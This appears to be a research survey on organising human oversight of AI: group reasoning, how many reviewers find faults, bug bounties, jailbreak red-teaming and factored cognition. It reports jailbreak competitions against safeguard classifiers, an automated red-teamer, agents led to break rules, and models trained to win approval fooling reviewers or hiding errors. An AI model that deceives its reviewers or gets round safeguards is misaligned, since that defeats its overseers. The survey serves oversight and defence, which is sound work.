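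Two critiques appeared in 2017. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran their own experiments and found that members' IQs accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, while turn-taking and the number of women made no significant difference. In *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, Crede and Howardson reanalysed six existing samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They also suspected that some groups had hardly tried, and a group that makes no effort does badly on every task, which can look like low general ability.

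Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data did not support this explanation. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) made a larger defence in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, which combined 22 studies covering 1,356 groups. They found strong support for a general factor, and how a group worked together predicted its score better than its members' skill did. Woolley and Malone, who had both worked on the original study, also co-wrote this one.

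A separate meta-analysis, *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), was less favourable to a collective intelligence factor. It found a correlation of 0.26 between the factor and performance on other group tasks, so the factor explained about 7% of the variation. Three of the eight samples it combined came from studies that had not controlled for members' intelligence.

The choice of tasks may explain some of the disagreement. Blanchard and colleagues gave 105 pairs reasoning problems with definite answers and found a correlation of 0.65 between individual intelligence and the pair's collective score. Reading emotions still helped, but less than intelligence or confidence, and equal turn-taking made no difference. But they used versions of the same reasoning test to measure individuals and pairs, so a high correlation isn't surprising. Intelligence may matter less for planning a shopping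 trip, which depends more on cooperation.

A correlation of 0.26 is too weak to rely much on a general teamwork test when choosing overseers. It would be better to test candidate teams on the kind of AI output they will review. The general test also compares teams with each other rather than with their own members, so a team with a high score might still do worse than its best member.

### Does diversity beat ability?

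In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem that Page later called "diversity trumps ability". *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise* notes that people have used it to argue for diversity in university education, scientific communities and the armed forces, and that some have used it in a larger case against experts. AI oversight would be much easier to staff if a varied group of ordinary reviewers could reliably beat a group of top specialists.

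Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example of how the theorem works. There are four possible solutions to a problem, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, in order from worst to best. Each of three problem solvers can improve some solutions but gets stuck on others:

| Starting from | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | Reaches *b* | Stuck | Reaches *b* |
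| *b* | Stuck | Reaches *c* | Stuck |
| *c* | Reaches *d* | Stuck | Stuck |

Solver 1 has the best average result, but a team of copies of Solver 1 would get stuck at *b*. If Solver 2 joins, the team always reaches *d*, because Solver 2 can take it from *b* to *c*. Solver 3 has the same average as Solver 2 but adds nothing, because Solver 1 can already get from *a* to *b*.

The theorem generalises this. It assumes that every solver sometimes gets stuck, but that every solution except the best can be improved by at least one of them. Under some further conditions, a large enough random sample of solvers will outperform an equally large group of the best solvers from a much bigger sample.

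The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argued that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. Thompson illustrates the proof with six types of solver. Fifty solvers drawn at random will almost certainly include all six types, so together they can always find the best solution. The best 50 out of 10,000 draws will almost certainly be 50 copies of the best type, which all get stuck in the same places. Page had applied the theorem to hiring 200 employees from a pool of thousands, but employers don't choose among large numbers of identical applicants. Thompson also found that the theorem as originally stated needed an extra assumption, that no two solutions are equally good.

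Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation in which ten search procedures picked at random beat the ten best. Thompson reproduced the result but found that groups chosen to be as diverse as possible, by Hong and Page's own measure, did worse than the typical random group. This suggests that randomness, rather than diversity so measured, explains the random groups' success. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* defends the theorem, arguing that Thompson misunderstands how social scientists use mathematics, but accepts that the point about randomness is valuable.

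Thompson seems right that employers can't use the theorem to decide whom to hire. The idea behind Romaniega's example is still sound, because a reviewer is most useful where colleagues get stuck. In *Ability and Diversity of Skills*, Geller and Misiurewicz use a model without identical copies, in which a team does better if its members become more able or their skills overlap less. In one of their examples, ability matters more on easier problems and diversity on harder ones.

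They find that diversity is even more valuable for defending against attacks. Suppose there are 20 ways to attack a system, and each of two defenders can block ten of them, each with probability 70%. If both cover the same ten, they will stop about 46% of attacks that use one randomly chosen method. If each covers a different ten, they will stop 70%. When an attack uses two methods at once and they have to block both, they will stop about 20% if they cover the same ten and 49% if they cover different ones.

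For oversight, the theorem's most important assumption is that everyone agrees on which solutions are better. Solver 1 therefore accepts Solver 2's move from *b* to *c* and continues from there. Programmers trying to speed up code can work this way because they can time each version. Reviewers who disagree about whether an AI's explanation is honest have no such test, so a reviewer with an unusual but correct view may lose the argument.

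### Matching experiments to oversight tasks

None of these groups was reviewing work by an AI, let alone one trained to win people's approval, but some oversight tasks resemble the experiments more than others do:

| Oversight task | Closest experiment | How to organise the team |
|---|---|---|
| Working out why a program gives wrong results | Letters-to-numbers problems | Start with about three people working together |
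| Deciding on a model's release from several teams' findings | Hidden profiles | Circulate each team's findings before discussing the decision |
| Judging quickly whether an AI's action looks suspicious | Bahrami and colleagues' pairs | Match people of similar skill and ask how confident they are |
| Improving a defence when tests show whether a change helped | Hong and Page's solvers | Choose people who get stuck in different places |

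A task can also move from one row to another, depending on the evidence a reviewer offers. When a reviewer says only that a program "looks wrong", colleagues have to trust that judgement, but if the reviewer finds an input that crashes the program, they can run it themselves. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, students approved partly broken code that passed their own simple tests. One student with a failing test could probably have convinced a whole group. Requiring reviewers to back up objections with a failing test, a contradictory passage or a counterexample would make it easier for a lone reviewer to win over the others. Ignoring objections that lack such evidence would be a mistake, though, because some serious problems, such as a subtly misleading summary, may be hard to demonstrate.

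## Finding faults: how many reviewers or red-teamers it takes

A reviewer who can demonstrate a fault, for example with a failing test, doesn't need a majority to agree. So a group that searches for faults can do far better than the same group voting on whether faults exist. How much better depends on each reviewer's detection rate and on whether the reviewers all miss the same faults.

### One finder is enough

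Suppose each of *n* reviewers finds a particular fault with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all of them miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n* so, as with repeated attempts at a FrontierMath problem, the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 30%, five reviewers find the fault 83% of the time. Faults that are harder to see need many more people:

| Detection rate of one reviewer | 2 reviewers | 5 reviewers | 20 reviewers | Reviewers needed for a 95% chance |
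|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51% | 83% | Over 99% | 9 |
| 10% | 19% | 41% | 88% | 29 |
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 18% | 299 |

When *p* is small, a 95% chance takes about 3/*p* reviewers.

Rejecting an answer after a single objection would have worked well for the readers whom the RLHF-trained model fooled. If nine such readers had made unrelated mistakes, they would have accepted only 2% of the wrong answers under this rule, compared with 83% under a majority vote.

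But false alarms add up in the same way. If each of the nine objected to 10% of the correct answers, the group would object to 61% of them. Someone therefore has to check the objections. Checking takes seconds if an objection comes with a failing test, but may take longer than the original review if the objection is that an argument seems misleading.

### Faults that everyone misses

An average detection rate of 30% doesn't mean that every fault has a 30% chance of being caught. Suppose half the faults are invisible to everyone and each reviewer finds each of the others 60% of the time. The average reviewer still finds 30% of the faults, but adding reviewers helps much less:

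| Reviewers | Every fault has a 30% chance | Half are invisible, half have a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% |
| 20 | Over 99% | 50% |

Any spread in difficulty has a similar but less extreme effect than invisible faults do, because the extra reviewers mostly rediscover the easy faults. If each reviewer had a 55% chance of finding any fault in one half and a 5% chance of finding any in the other, five reviewers would find about 60% of them. A large enough crowd would eventually find the rest, but it would never find invisible faults. An organisation that knows only its reviewers' average score can't tell whether the faults they miss are hard to find or invisible.

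Much of the evidence for the formula comes from usability testing, where people try out software and note what confuses them. *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) found that the formula fitted 11 studies well, some with ordinary users and others with evaluators who inspected the design. One user typically reveals about 31% of the problems, and this figure is the origin of a popular rule that five users are enough to find 85%.

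MeasuringU's *Sample Sizes for Usability Studies* points out that the rule covers only problems that the chosen users and tasks could reveal. Five office workers who test a program's printing function won't discover that blind users can't open the menu. The rule also describes a problem of average frequency. MeasuringU calculates that if a problem affects one user in ten, a test needs 22 users for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. Its example is the "butterfly ballot", a confusing ballot paper used in Florida in the 2000 presidential election.

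How many problems a group finds also depends on who happens to be in it. In a usability test with 60 users, some random groups of five found 99% of the problems and others found only 55%. The worst group of 20 found 95%. So a larger group makes the result more dependable, even when the average group of five does well.

A fault can also stay hidden for years until a new kind of reviewer finds it. MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026) reports a flaw in low-level software that most servers run on. An Anthropic model found it, and so did Google. It's hard to know whether earlier reviewers had looked at the code and missed the flaw (a tiny *p*) or had never looked closely (a tiny *n*). More reviewers of the same kind would have helped only in the second case.

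### Estimating what remains

When two reviewers search the same work separately, the overlap between the faults they find helps estimate how many they both missed. Biologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 faults, another finds 15, and ten are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's faults. If that reviewer also found half of all the faults, there must be 30. Together the two have found 25, so about five remain. In general, if the reviewers find *a* and *b* faults and share *m*, the estimated total is

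*N* = *ab*/*m*.

The estimate assumes that the faults one reviewer finds are no easier than the rest for the other reviewer to find, which is usually false. Suppose there are 100 faults and two reviewers each find 30. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of finding any given fault, they will have about nine in common, and the formula correctly gives a total of 100. If half the faults are invisible to both reviewers, all their finds come from the same 50, so they will have about 18 in common and the formula gives a total of 50. The reviewers have then found 42 different faults and would expect eight more, when 58 remain.

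Capture-recapture tends to underestimate the number of remaining faults when reviewers have the same blind spots, which is when an overseer most needs a warning. It can also overestimate the number when two reviewers agree to examine different halves of a program, because they will find almost none of the same faults even if few faults remain undetected.

Software engineers have checked such estimates against programs and documents whose faults they already knew. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand and colleagues (2000) found that with too few inspectors no version of the method was accurate enough, and that the estimates could be much too low. They recommended a version that allows some faults to be harder to find than others, but even that version has no data on the hard faults if no inspector has found any of them.

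A large estimate is therefore more informative to an overseer of AI than a small one. If two teams test a model for a week and find almost entirely different problems, they should probably keep looking. If they find the same problems, they may have found nearly everything, or they may think alike.

### Planted errors

Planting errors avoids part of this difficulty, because the organiser knows how many there are. Medical journals have tested their own peer reviewers this way. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) introduced eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. The 221 who responded commented on an average of two. In another trial that year, Baxt and colleagues gave 203 reviewers for an emergency medicine journal a fictitious paper with ten major errors, and the reviewers missed about two thirds of them. More than two thirds of the reviewers didn't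 notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

Schroter and colleagues (2008) ran the largest of these trials, sending 607 reviewers three papers each, one at a time. Each paper contained nine major errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine in the first paper, or 29%. Some then received training, which had little effect.

If the major errors were equally hard to find and reviewers were independent, two reviewers at this rate would find 49% of them and three would find 64%. A journal that uses two or three reviewers probably finds fewer, because the errors weren't equally hard to find. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper noticed that its authors had assigned patients to treatments in a biased way, and they must have noticed most of the other errors much less often.

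A reviewer can reach the right verdict while missing most of the faults. In Baxt and colleagues' trial, more than half the reviewers recommended rejection, although they had found only 39% of the major errors on average. Such a review is enough if the overseer only has to decide whether to accept the work, but not if the developer plans to fix the listed faults and then treat the result as safe.

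Porter and colleagues (1997) tested team size at a company developing commercial software. For each piece of code, they randomly chose whether one or two teams would inspect it, and whether each team would have one, two or four reviewers. The reviewers came from a pool of 11 experienced developers. Neither the size of the team nor the number of teams made a significant difference to how many defects the reviewers found.

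With *p* at 30%, the formula predicts that going from one reviewer to four should raise the share of defects found from 30% to 76%. A study of this size could have missed a small effect, but it would probably have detected one that large. A follow-up analysis found that much more of the variation came from who the reviewers were and which code they inspected. Porter and colleagues concluded that better ways of detecting defects would help more than reorganising the teams.

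These results suggest measuring what the second and third reviewers add before paying for a tenth, though they don't mean that one reviewer is always enough. A company that oversees AI could measure this by planting errors in a sample of the AI's work, including some that an AI has tried to hide, and counting the errors that only one reviewer catches.

### Bug bounties

In a *bug bounty*, a company pays outsiders who report faults in its software. Anyone who qualifies can search, so the company gets many reviewers with different habits and pays only for results. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) collected 40 real bounties with awards from $10 to $30,485. One report can therefore be worth thousands of others, so counting reports is a poor way to compare two groups of searchers.

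*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared outsiders paid to report vulnerabilities with employees. Over three years, Google paid about $580,000 for 501 reports on its Chrome browser, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 on Firefox. These reports accounted for 28% of the vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Each program cost roughly as much as one full-time security researcher, but the outsiders together found more vulnerabilities than any single employee did.

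The crowd was much better than a lone expert at finding vulnerabilities, for a similar price. But others, including the companies' own staff, found around three quarters of the listed vulnerabilities, so the crowd could not replace a team that knew the code.

The software developer Eric Raymond said that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Maillart and colleagues (2017) tested this claim on public bug bounty programs run through HackerOne, a company that organises bounties for others. They found that each person could expect to discover only a limited number of bugs in any one program, but newcomers found bugs that earlier participants had missed, which is a good reason to keep recruiting.

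The chance of a new discovery fell roughly in proportion to 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since the program's launch. After ten times as long, it was about 40% of what it had been. If every bug were equally hard to find, a steady crowd would run out of them much faster. A mix of a few easy bugs and many hard ones would produce a slow decline, and later finds did earn higher rewards on average. Part of the decline came from hunters leaving older programs for new ones.

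Automated systems are now part of these crowds. In August 2025, Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* reported that Xbow had become the first autonomous system to top HackerOne's global ranking. That made it more productive than any single hunter on the list, at least by HackerOne's points, but not necessarily more productive than all of them together.

### Who searches AI systems for weaknesses

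A *red team* is a group of people or programs assigned to find a system's weaknesses before others do. Red teams testing AI models often look for *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to give answers its safeguards should block. A *universal jailbreak* works for a wide range of questions.

Ganguli and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, hired 324 US crowdworkers to try to get harmful answers out of Anthropic's early models. They collected 38,961 attempts. About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of these, so the effective number of red-teamers was much smaller than the number hired. Reviewers often disagreed about whether an attempt had succeeded.

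Few crowdworkers can tell whether an answer about biological weapons is dangerous or nonsense, though they can recognise an insult. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) recommended using specialists for such subjects and having them collectively spend more than 100 hours with a model. Anthropic had spent over 150 hours working with biosecurity experts.

Later efforts recruited people for their skill at breaking safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic invited people to attack a prototype of its classifiers, separate models that screen users' prompts and the main model's answers. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months without finding a universal jailbreak. In February 2025 the company opened a newer version to the public for a week, and HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* counts 339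 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000, but only one used a universal jailbreak.

The biggest public competition of that spring was far larger, with nearly 2,000 people making 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded (Zou et al., 2025, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*).

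By 2026 the safeguards had become harder to break. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's results, describes a bounty for the company's biological-weapons classifiers and a separate cybersecurity test by two outside expert teams. The table lists both alongside the earlier searches.

| Search | Who took part | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, 2022 | 324 paid workers | 38,961 attempts | Many kinds of harmful answers |
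| Classifier prototype, 2024 | 183 invited participants | Over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Public classifier challenge, 2025 | 339 participants | About 3,700 hours | Four teams passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak |
| Public agent competition, 2025 | Nearly 2,000 participants | 1.8 million attempts | Over 60,000 successes |
| Biological-weapons bounty, reported in 2026 | Bounty participants | 430 hours | A severe jailbreak for one of eight questions, weaker ones for three |
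| Cybersecurity test, reported in 2026 | Two expert teams | Over 225 hours | No universal jailbreak on either of two new models |

The table can't show whether crowds or experts are better, because they attacked different targets. The 2024 prototype, for example, refused many harmless questions. The version the public faced in 2025 was more permissive, which probably made it easier to break.

The figures are more useful for showing how rare success can be. In the 2025 agent competition, about 3% of attempts worked. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one would succeed 29% of the time in ten attempts and 97% of the time in 100. Nearly all the agents broke a rule in most scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts, which roughly matches this calculation.

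The classifier challenge was much harder. Counting each winning team as one person, about 1.2% of participants passed every level. A random group of ten participants would have an 11% chance of including a winner, and a 90% chance would require about 194 people. A large contest is useful partly because it identifies the few who can do this, so the company can then hire or invite them instead of picking people at random again. Anthropic followed this approach in its next bounty, which ran until 18 May 2025. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited participants from the 2024 program and let other experienced red-teamers apply. Rewards went up to $25,000, according to C# Corner's *Strengthening AI safety new bug bounty program launch*. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* now accepts reports all year from people it has admitted.

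Access can matter as much as skill. The US and British governments' AI testing bodies, CAISI and AISI, sent small teams of experts to test Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic gave them prototypes before release and versions of its models with different levels of protection. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* concludes that deeper access led to more sophisticated discoveries. By the detection formula, one tester whose access raises *p* from 1% to 30% is as likely to find a fault as about 35 testers without that access.

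Public crowds outperformed automated attacks in one 2025 study. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested published defences with both automated attacks and a contest with more than 500 participants. The automated attacks beat most of the defences, while the participants collectively beat every one they faced. Within about a year, Anthropic reported the opposite result for its own safeguards.

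### Anthropic's threshold against a crowd

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) set itself the goal of developing a red-teaming method that would outperform the hundreds of people in its bug bounty combined. Its policy on catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes a version of this goal among the safeguards planned for AI that can automate research. The policy requires internal red-teaming to find potential jailbreaks better than "the collective abilities of the participants in our established bug bounty programs".

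This is an unusual yardstick for an AI company, since most comparisons are with a single expert or an unspecified human. Anthropic explained that it may eventually face attackers more sophisticated than its bounty can simulate, including large state-sponsored teams. It gave itself until January 2027.

On 19 October 2026, Anthropic declared the goal complete. By the test it had set, an automated system's findings had to be more substantial overall than those from its April to September bounties, and Anthropic judged that they were. It had compared the two on eight questions for each of three generations of biological-weapons classifiers. The system beat the best human submission on 23 of the 24 pairs of question and classifier, and tied on the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

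Beating the best submission is much harder than beating the average participant. The crowd got credit for its most successful member on each question, as in an any-solver score, and still lost to the system, called Anvil. In another test, of whether outsiders could extract a model's hidden reasoning, 智东西 reports that Anvil made its first substantial find after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200. The worst leaks each side found were about equally severe.

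Scoring decisions affected the cybersecurity comparison. The outside experts attempted 22 combinations of tasks and models and reported success on 11. Anthropic rejected nine of those 11 because it required the protected model to do all the work itself. Anvil succeeded on all 24 combinations under this strict rule. The rule makes sense for measuring one model's safeguards, but a real attacker wouldn't care which system did the work.

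The crowd may also have been smaller than "hundreds of participants" suggests. The 430 hours in the biological-weapons bounty were spread over more than seven weeks, which is about the work of one and a half full-time employees. The public challenge of 2025 attracted more than eight times as many hours in a single week. A crowd of several hundred isn't a very demanding yardstick if most of them spend an hour or two, and Anthropic's result would be easier to interpret if the company also reported how many people took part and how long each one worked.

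#### Breadth as well as severity

Anthropic also had Claude sort the strategies in samples of the human and automated attempts into 54 types. The humans used 48 of these and Anvil used 36, with 30 in common. Anvil got better average results on 21 of the 30 shared types. The strategies in the six types that only Anvil used had a higher median score (0.65) than those in the 18 types that only the humans used (0.38).

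The crowd's findings were more varied than Anvil's, though less severe. If Anthropic had relied on Anvil alone, it would have missed a third of the types in the samples. Most of the missed types were less dangerous against 2026 classifiers, but a type that barely works on one generation of safeguards may work better on the next.

Capture-recapture gives an estimated total of 48 × 36/30, or about 58 types, only four more than the two sides found. This is probably too low, because researchers can give Anvil starting ideas, which may make it more likely to repeat what humans have tried. Both sides could also share blind spots that a future attacker doesn't have. The number of types depends, too, on how finely Claude sorted them.

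#### Attackers need only one fault

Even a better red team may not be good enough. Suppose a system has 20 serious weaknesses, the red team has a 95% chance of finding each one, and the developer fixes those it finds. The chance that the team finds all 20 is only 36%. If an attacker has a 10% chance of finding any given weakness, one attacker has about a 10% chance of finding at least one that the red team missed. With ten attackers searching independently, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 48%.

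Having more people helps attackers find faults just as it helps defenders, and attackers don't have to report what they find. Beating a bounty crowd therefore isn't evidence that a red team can keep up with a state that employs hundreds of people full-time. Such a state could also build its own version of Anvil. For now, Anthropic has an advantage because it can run its attacking model without safeguards. In one test with the safeguards on, they blocked 97% of Anvil's sessions. This advantage will shrink as attackers get equally capable models without safeguards.

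A more direct measure would be the share of weaknesses found by outsiders that the internal red team had already found. This share, *m*/*b* in capture-recapture, estimates the red team's detection rate for the kinds of weakness outsiders can see. Anthropic could calculate it from all later bounty reports and weight it by severity. In the samples above, Anvil had found 30 of the crowd's 48 types, or 63%.

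## Dividing a task among specialists

Adding reviewers doesn't help much if none of them can judge the work. A plan for a new hospital may involve medicine, engineering, finance and law, and nobody knows enough to judge all of it. But a fire-safety engineer can judge the escape routes, and an accountant can judge the budget. If someone can combine these judgements correctly, the group can assess a plan that no member could assess alone.

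### Splitting one question

In *iterated amplification*, the training method proposed by Christiano and colleagues, a person splits hard questions and an AI answers the parts. One of their examples is the choice between two designs for a public transit system. People's unaided judgement may be poor, and it would take about ten years to see real results. The person can instead ask narrower questions and then split those again. One branch might go like this:

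| Question | Parts |
|---|---|
| Which design is better? | Which is more useful? Which costs less? What could go wrong with each? |
| Which costs less? | What will construction, maintenance and disruption to the city cost? |
| What will construction cost? | What did similar projects cost? How does this one differ from them? |

Someone can answer much of the last row by looking things up, then combine the answers level by level up to the original question. Combining them takes value judgements, such as which risks are acceptable, and Christiano and colleagues hope the AI will learn those too.

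At the start of training, the AI's answers are random, so the person answers the easiest questions alone and the AI learns to copy those answers. The person then takes slightly harder questions, splits them into easier ones that the AI can now answer, and combines the results. The AI trains on the combined answers until it can answer the harder questions in one step, and the cycle repeats. A second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, so the person doesn't have to produce every training example.

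Christiano and colleagues tested this on five toy problems. In one, the AI had to work out where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle. To find its position after 20 shuffles, it helps to ask where it is after ten, then where an item starting there would be after ten more. The AI learned almost as fast as one trained on correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of splitting, depending on the problem, while ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. But a program did the splitting, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can split realistic questions.

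Their main reason for optimism is that human organisations often outperform individuals. They also think copies of an AI should be easier to coordinate than people, because the copies have no office politics and can work one after another if the task requires it. Splitting the task only has to improve the answers a little in each round.

### Ought's experiments with people

The research organisation Ought studied the same idea under the name *factored cognition*, which means breaking thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks. In a thought experiment from Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a person has 15 minutes to answer a question but can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each. If every copy can delegate to 100 more, and each of those to another 100, the total is about a million 15-minute sessions, or 126 years of full-time work. That labour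 is useful only if the question divides into 15-minute pieces, and a person who knows no physics may not know which pieces to ask for.

An experiment in 2018 tested an extreme version with 103 volunteer programmers. Each worked for ten minutes on a mathematical programming problem, then handed the notes and code to someone who had not seen the work. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, reports that the programmers started 40 problems and solved four. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The longest chain involved 41 people and failed, probably in part because of a one-line bug that remained at the end.

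One participant recalled spending a whole turn reading ten pages of notes. That participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that a relay of inexperienced people is probably less efficient than one person on problems like these. The results don't show that splitting fails in general, because the programmers had little practice and little time. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, so many chains stopped before even a lone programmer would have finished.

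Ought (2020) later tried judging arguments, a task closer to oversight. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then argued for the claim with subclaims and quotations from the review, and a second expert added quotations that counted against it. Each judgement covered a single step, such as whether some quotations supported a subclaim or whether the subclaims supported the main claim. Judges did not see the other steps. The group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

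With the best settings, this procedure accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only one of 25 false ones. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the results, and they were very strict. A step failed if any judge gave it less than about a 23% chance of being valid. Under another rule, a step passed if roughly three quarters of its judges gave it at least even odds. Only 60% of the claims accepted under that rule were true, not much better than the 49% from accepting every claim. Judges disagreed widely and tended to believe claims, including false ones, so it helped to let a single sceptical judge reject a step.

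It isn't clear that the extra splitting helped. In a simpler version, judges saw the main claim and the relevant quotations together, without subclaims. With its own best settings, that version accepted 9 of 25 true claims and 2 of 26 false ones, which is too close to the results with subclaims to show which version was better.

Newer work also splits up instructions. *Steering LLMs to Assist Humans via Scalable Interactive Oversight* describes a way to turn a complex request into a tree of small decisions, so that people who couldn't specify or check a whole program can still guide the AI that writes it.

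### Specialists who can only rule things out

Copies of one person add working time but no new expertise. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses the knowledge of different specialists. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the problem isn't heart disease. Yin and colleagues show how to estimate an AI's accuracy from many such exclusions, even if nobody knows the right answers.

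The method applies to multiple-choice questions with *K* options, where each option belongs to a different specialist's field. For each question, the organiser picks one specialist at random and asks them whether the option in their field is correct. A "yes" reveals the right answer. Because the choice of specialist is random, a "no" is equally likely to rule out any of the *K* − 1 wrong options.

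Let *A* be the model's accuracy and *q* the share of exclusions that match the model's answer. A right answer never matches a correct exclusion. A wrong answer is one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, so it matches with probability 1/(*K* − 1). Therefore *q* = (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1), which gives

*A* = 1 − (*K* − 1)*q*.

With four options, if 5% of exclusions match the model's answers, the model is right 85% of the time.

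This measures the model's overall accuracy but doesn't find most of its mistakes. In the example, 15% of the answers are wrong, and the specialists have identified only a third of those. An overseer who wants to correct the answers has to ask more specialists about each question.

Exclusions also carry less information than known answers. With *n* exclusions, the variance of the estimate is (*A* + *K* − 2)(1 − *A*)/*n*. For a model that is right 85% of the time on four-option questions, 300 exclusions give a standard error of 3.8 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for 300 known answers. It takes 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* exclusions to match the precision of one known answer, which is about 3.4 in this example but 71 for a model that is right 20% of the time on 16-option questions.

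The "yes" answers partly make up for this. With four options, a randomly chosen specialist will say "yes" to about a quarter of the questions, so 400 questions yield about 100 known answers and 300 exclusions. Yin and colleagues give two ways to combine the two kinds of answer. One averages the accuracy estimates from each, giving more weight to the estimate with the smaller variance. The other finds the accuracy that makes all the observed results most likely. In this example, the separate estimates have standard errors of 3.6 and 3.8 points, and weighting by variance reduces the standard error to 2.6 points.

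#### What the experiments tested

Yin and colleagues first tried the method on small OpenAI models and standard tests, including MedQA (medical licensing questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The figures after ± are standard deviations:

| Test | Options | Accuracy from the full answer key | Estimate from exclusions alone | Exclusions and known answers, weighted by variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
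| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 78.0% | 77.0% ± 8.0 | 78.0% ± 1.8 |
| MedQA | 4 | 92.7% | 92.7% ± 2.7 | 91.9% ± 1.1 |
| GPQA | 4 | 59.5% | 59.2% ± 9.4 | 65.1% ± 3.3 |
| MATH | 5 | 44.2% | 48.4% ± 7.7 | 44.9% ± 2.4 |

The estimates from exclusions alone used 300 questions per test, or 120 for GPQA. Averaged over three runs, they were close to the figures from the full answer key, but single runs varied a lot. Across these tests, estimates from the same small number of known answers differed from the full-key figure by 1.9 percentage points on average, and adding exclusions reduced the difference to 1.4 points.

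A program, not specialists, generated the exclusions from the answer keys, so they were always correct and evenly spread. The experiments therefore confirm the statistics but don't show whether real specialists can supply exclusions that are good enough.

The researchers also used two datasets that resemble divided expertise. In one, an AI sorted Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. On the original 496 reports, its estimated accuracy was 19% using known answers and 11% using exclusions alone, but the exclusion estimate had a standard deviation of 16 points, making it too imprecise to be useful. With 3,269 reports, the estimates were 22% and 27%, and the standard deviation for exclusions fell to 6 points. The estimates agreed more closely on medical abstracts sorted by disease category, at 70% using known answers and 69% using exclusions.

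Exclusions can also guide the design of AI systems. Two programs, ADAS and AFlow, try out many ways of organising a language model's work and keep the ones that score well. When Yin and colleagues scored designs by exclusions instead of an answer key, both programs found designs that beat hand-made ones on three tests. The researchers tried the raw share of exclusions avoided and the corrected accuracy, and reported whichever did better. On GPQA, ADAS reached 47.2% with the raw score and 42.4% with the corrected one; on medical abstracts, the figures were 61.6% and 67.8%. The correction only rescales the score, so it can't change how designs rank on the same data. Some of the difference may be chance, though Yin and colleagues attribute such differences to the corrected score's larger variance.

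### When exclusions are uneven or wrong

The formula fails if some wrong options are more likely to be excluded than others. Suppose again that a model is right on 85% of four-option questions. If exclusions are even, they match its wrong answers a third of the time. Other rates give the wrong estimate:

| Chance that an exclusion matches a wrong answer | Share of all exclusions that match | Estimated accuracy |
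|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 95.5% |
| 33% | 5% | 85% |
| 60% | 9% | 73% |

Overseers should worry most about overestimates, because people who can choose what to exclude will probably pick something obviously wrong, while a capable AI's mistakes are usually plausible. In *CLImage* (Wang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), paid workers looked at images and picked one wrong label from four random ones. On one dataset the workers favoured "airplane" and "automobile" overall, but for pictures of vehicles they favoured animal labels, which are easier to rule out.

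Yin and colleagues avoid this by assigning the option at random. The problem could return if specialists are allowed to skip questions when they are unsure, because the remaining exclusions will mostly be the easy ones.

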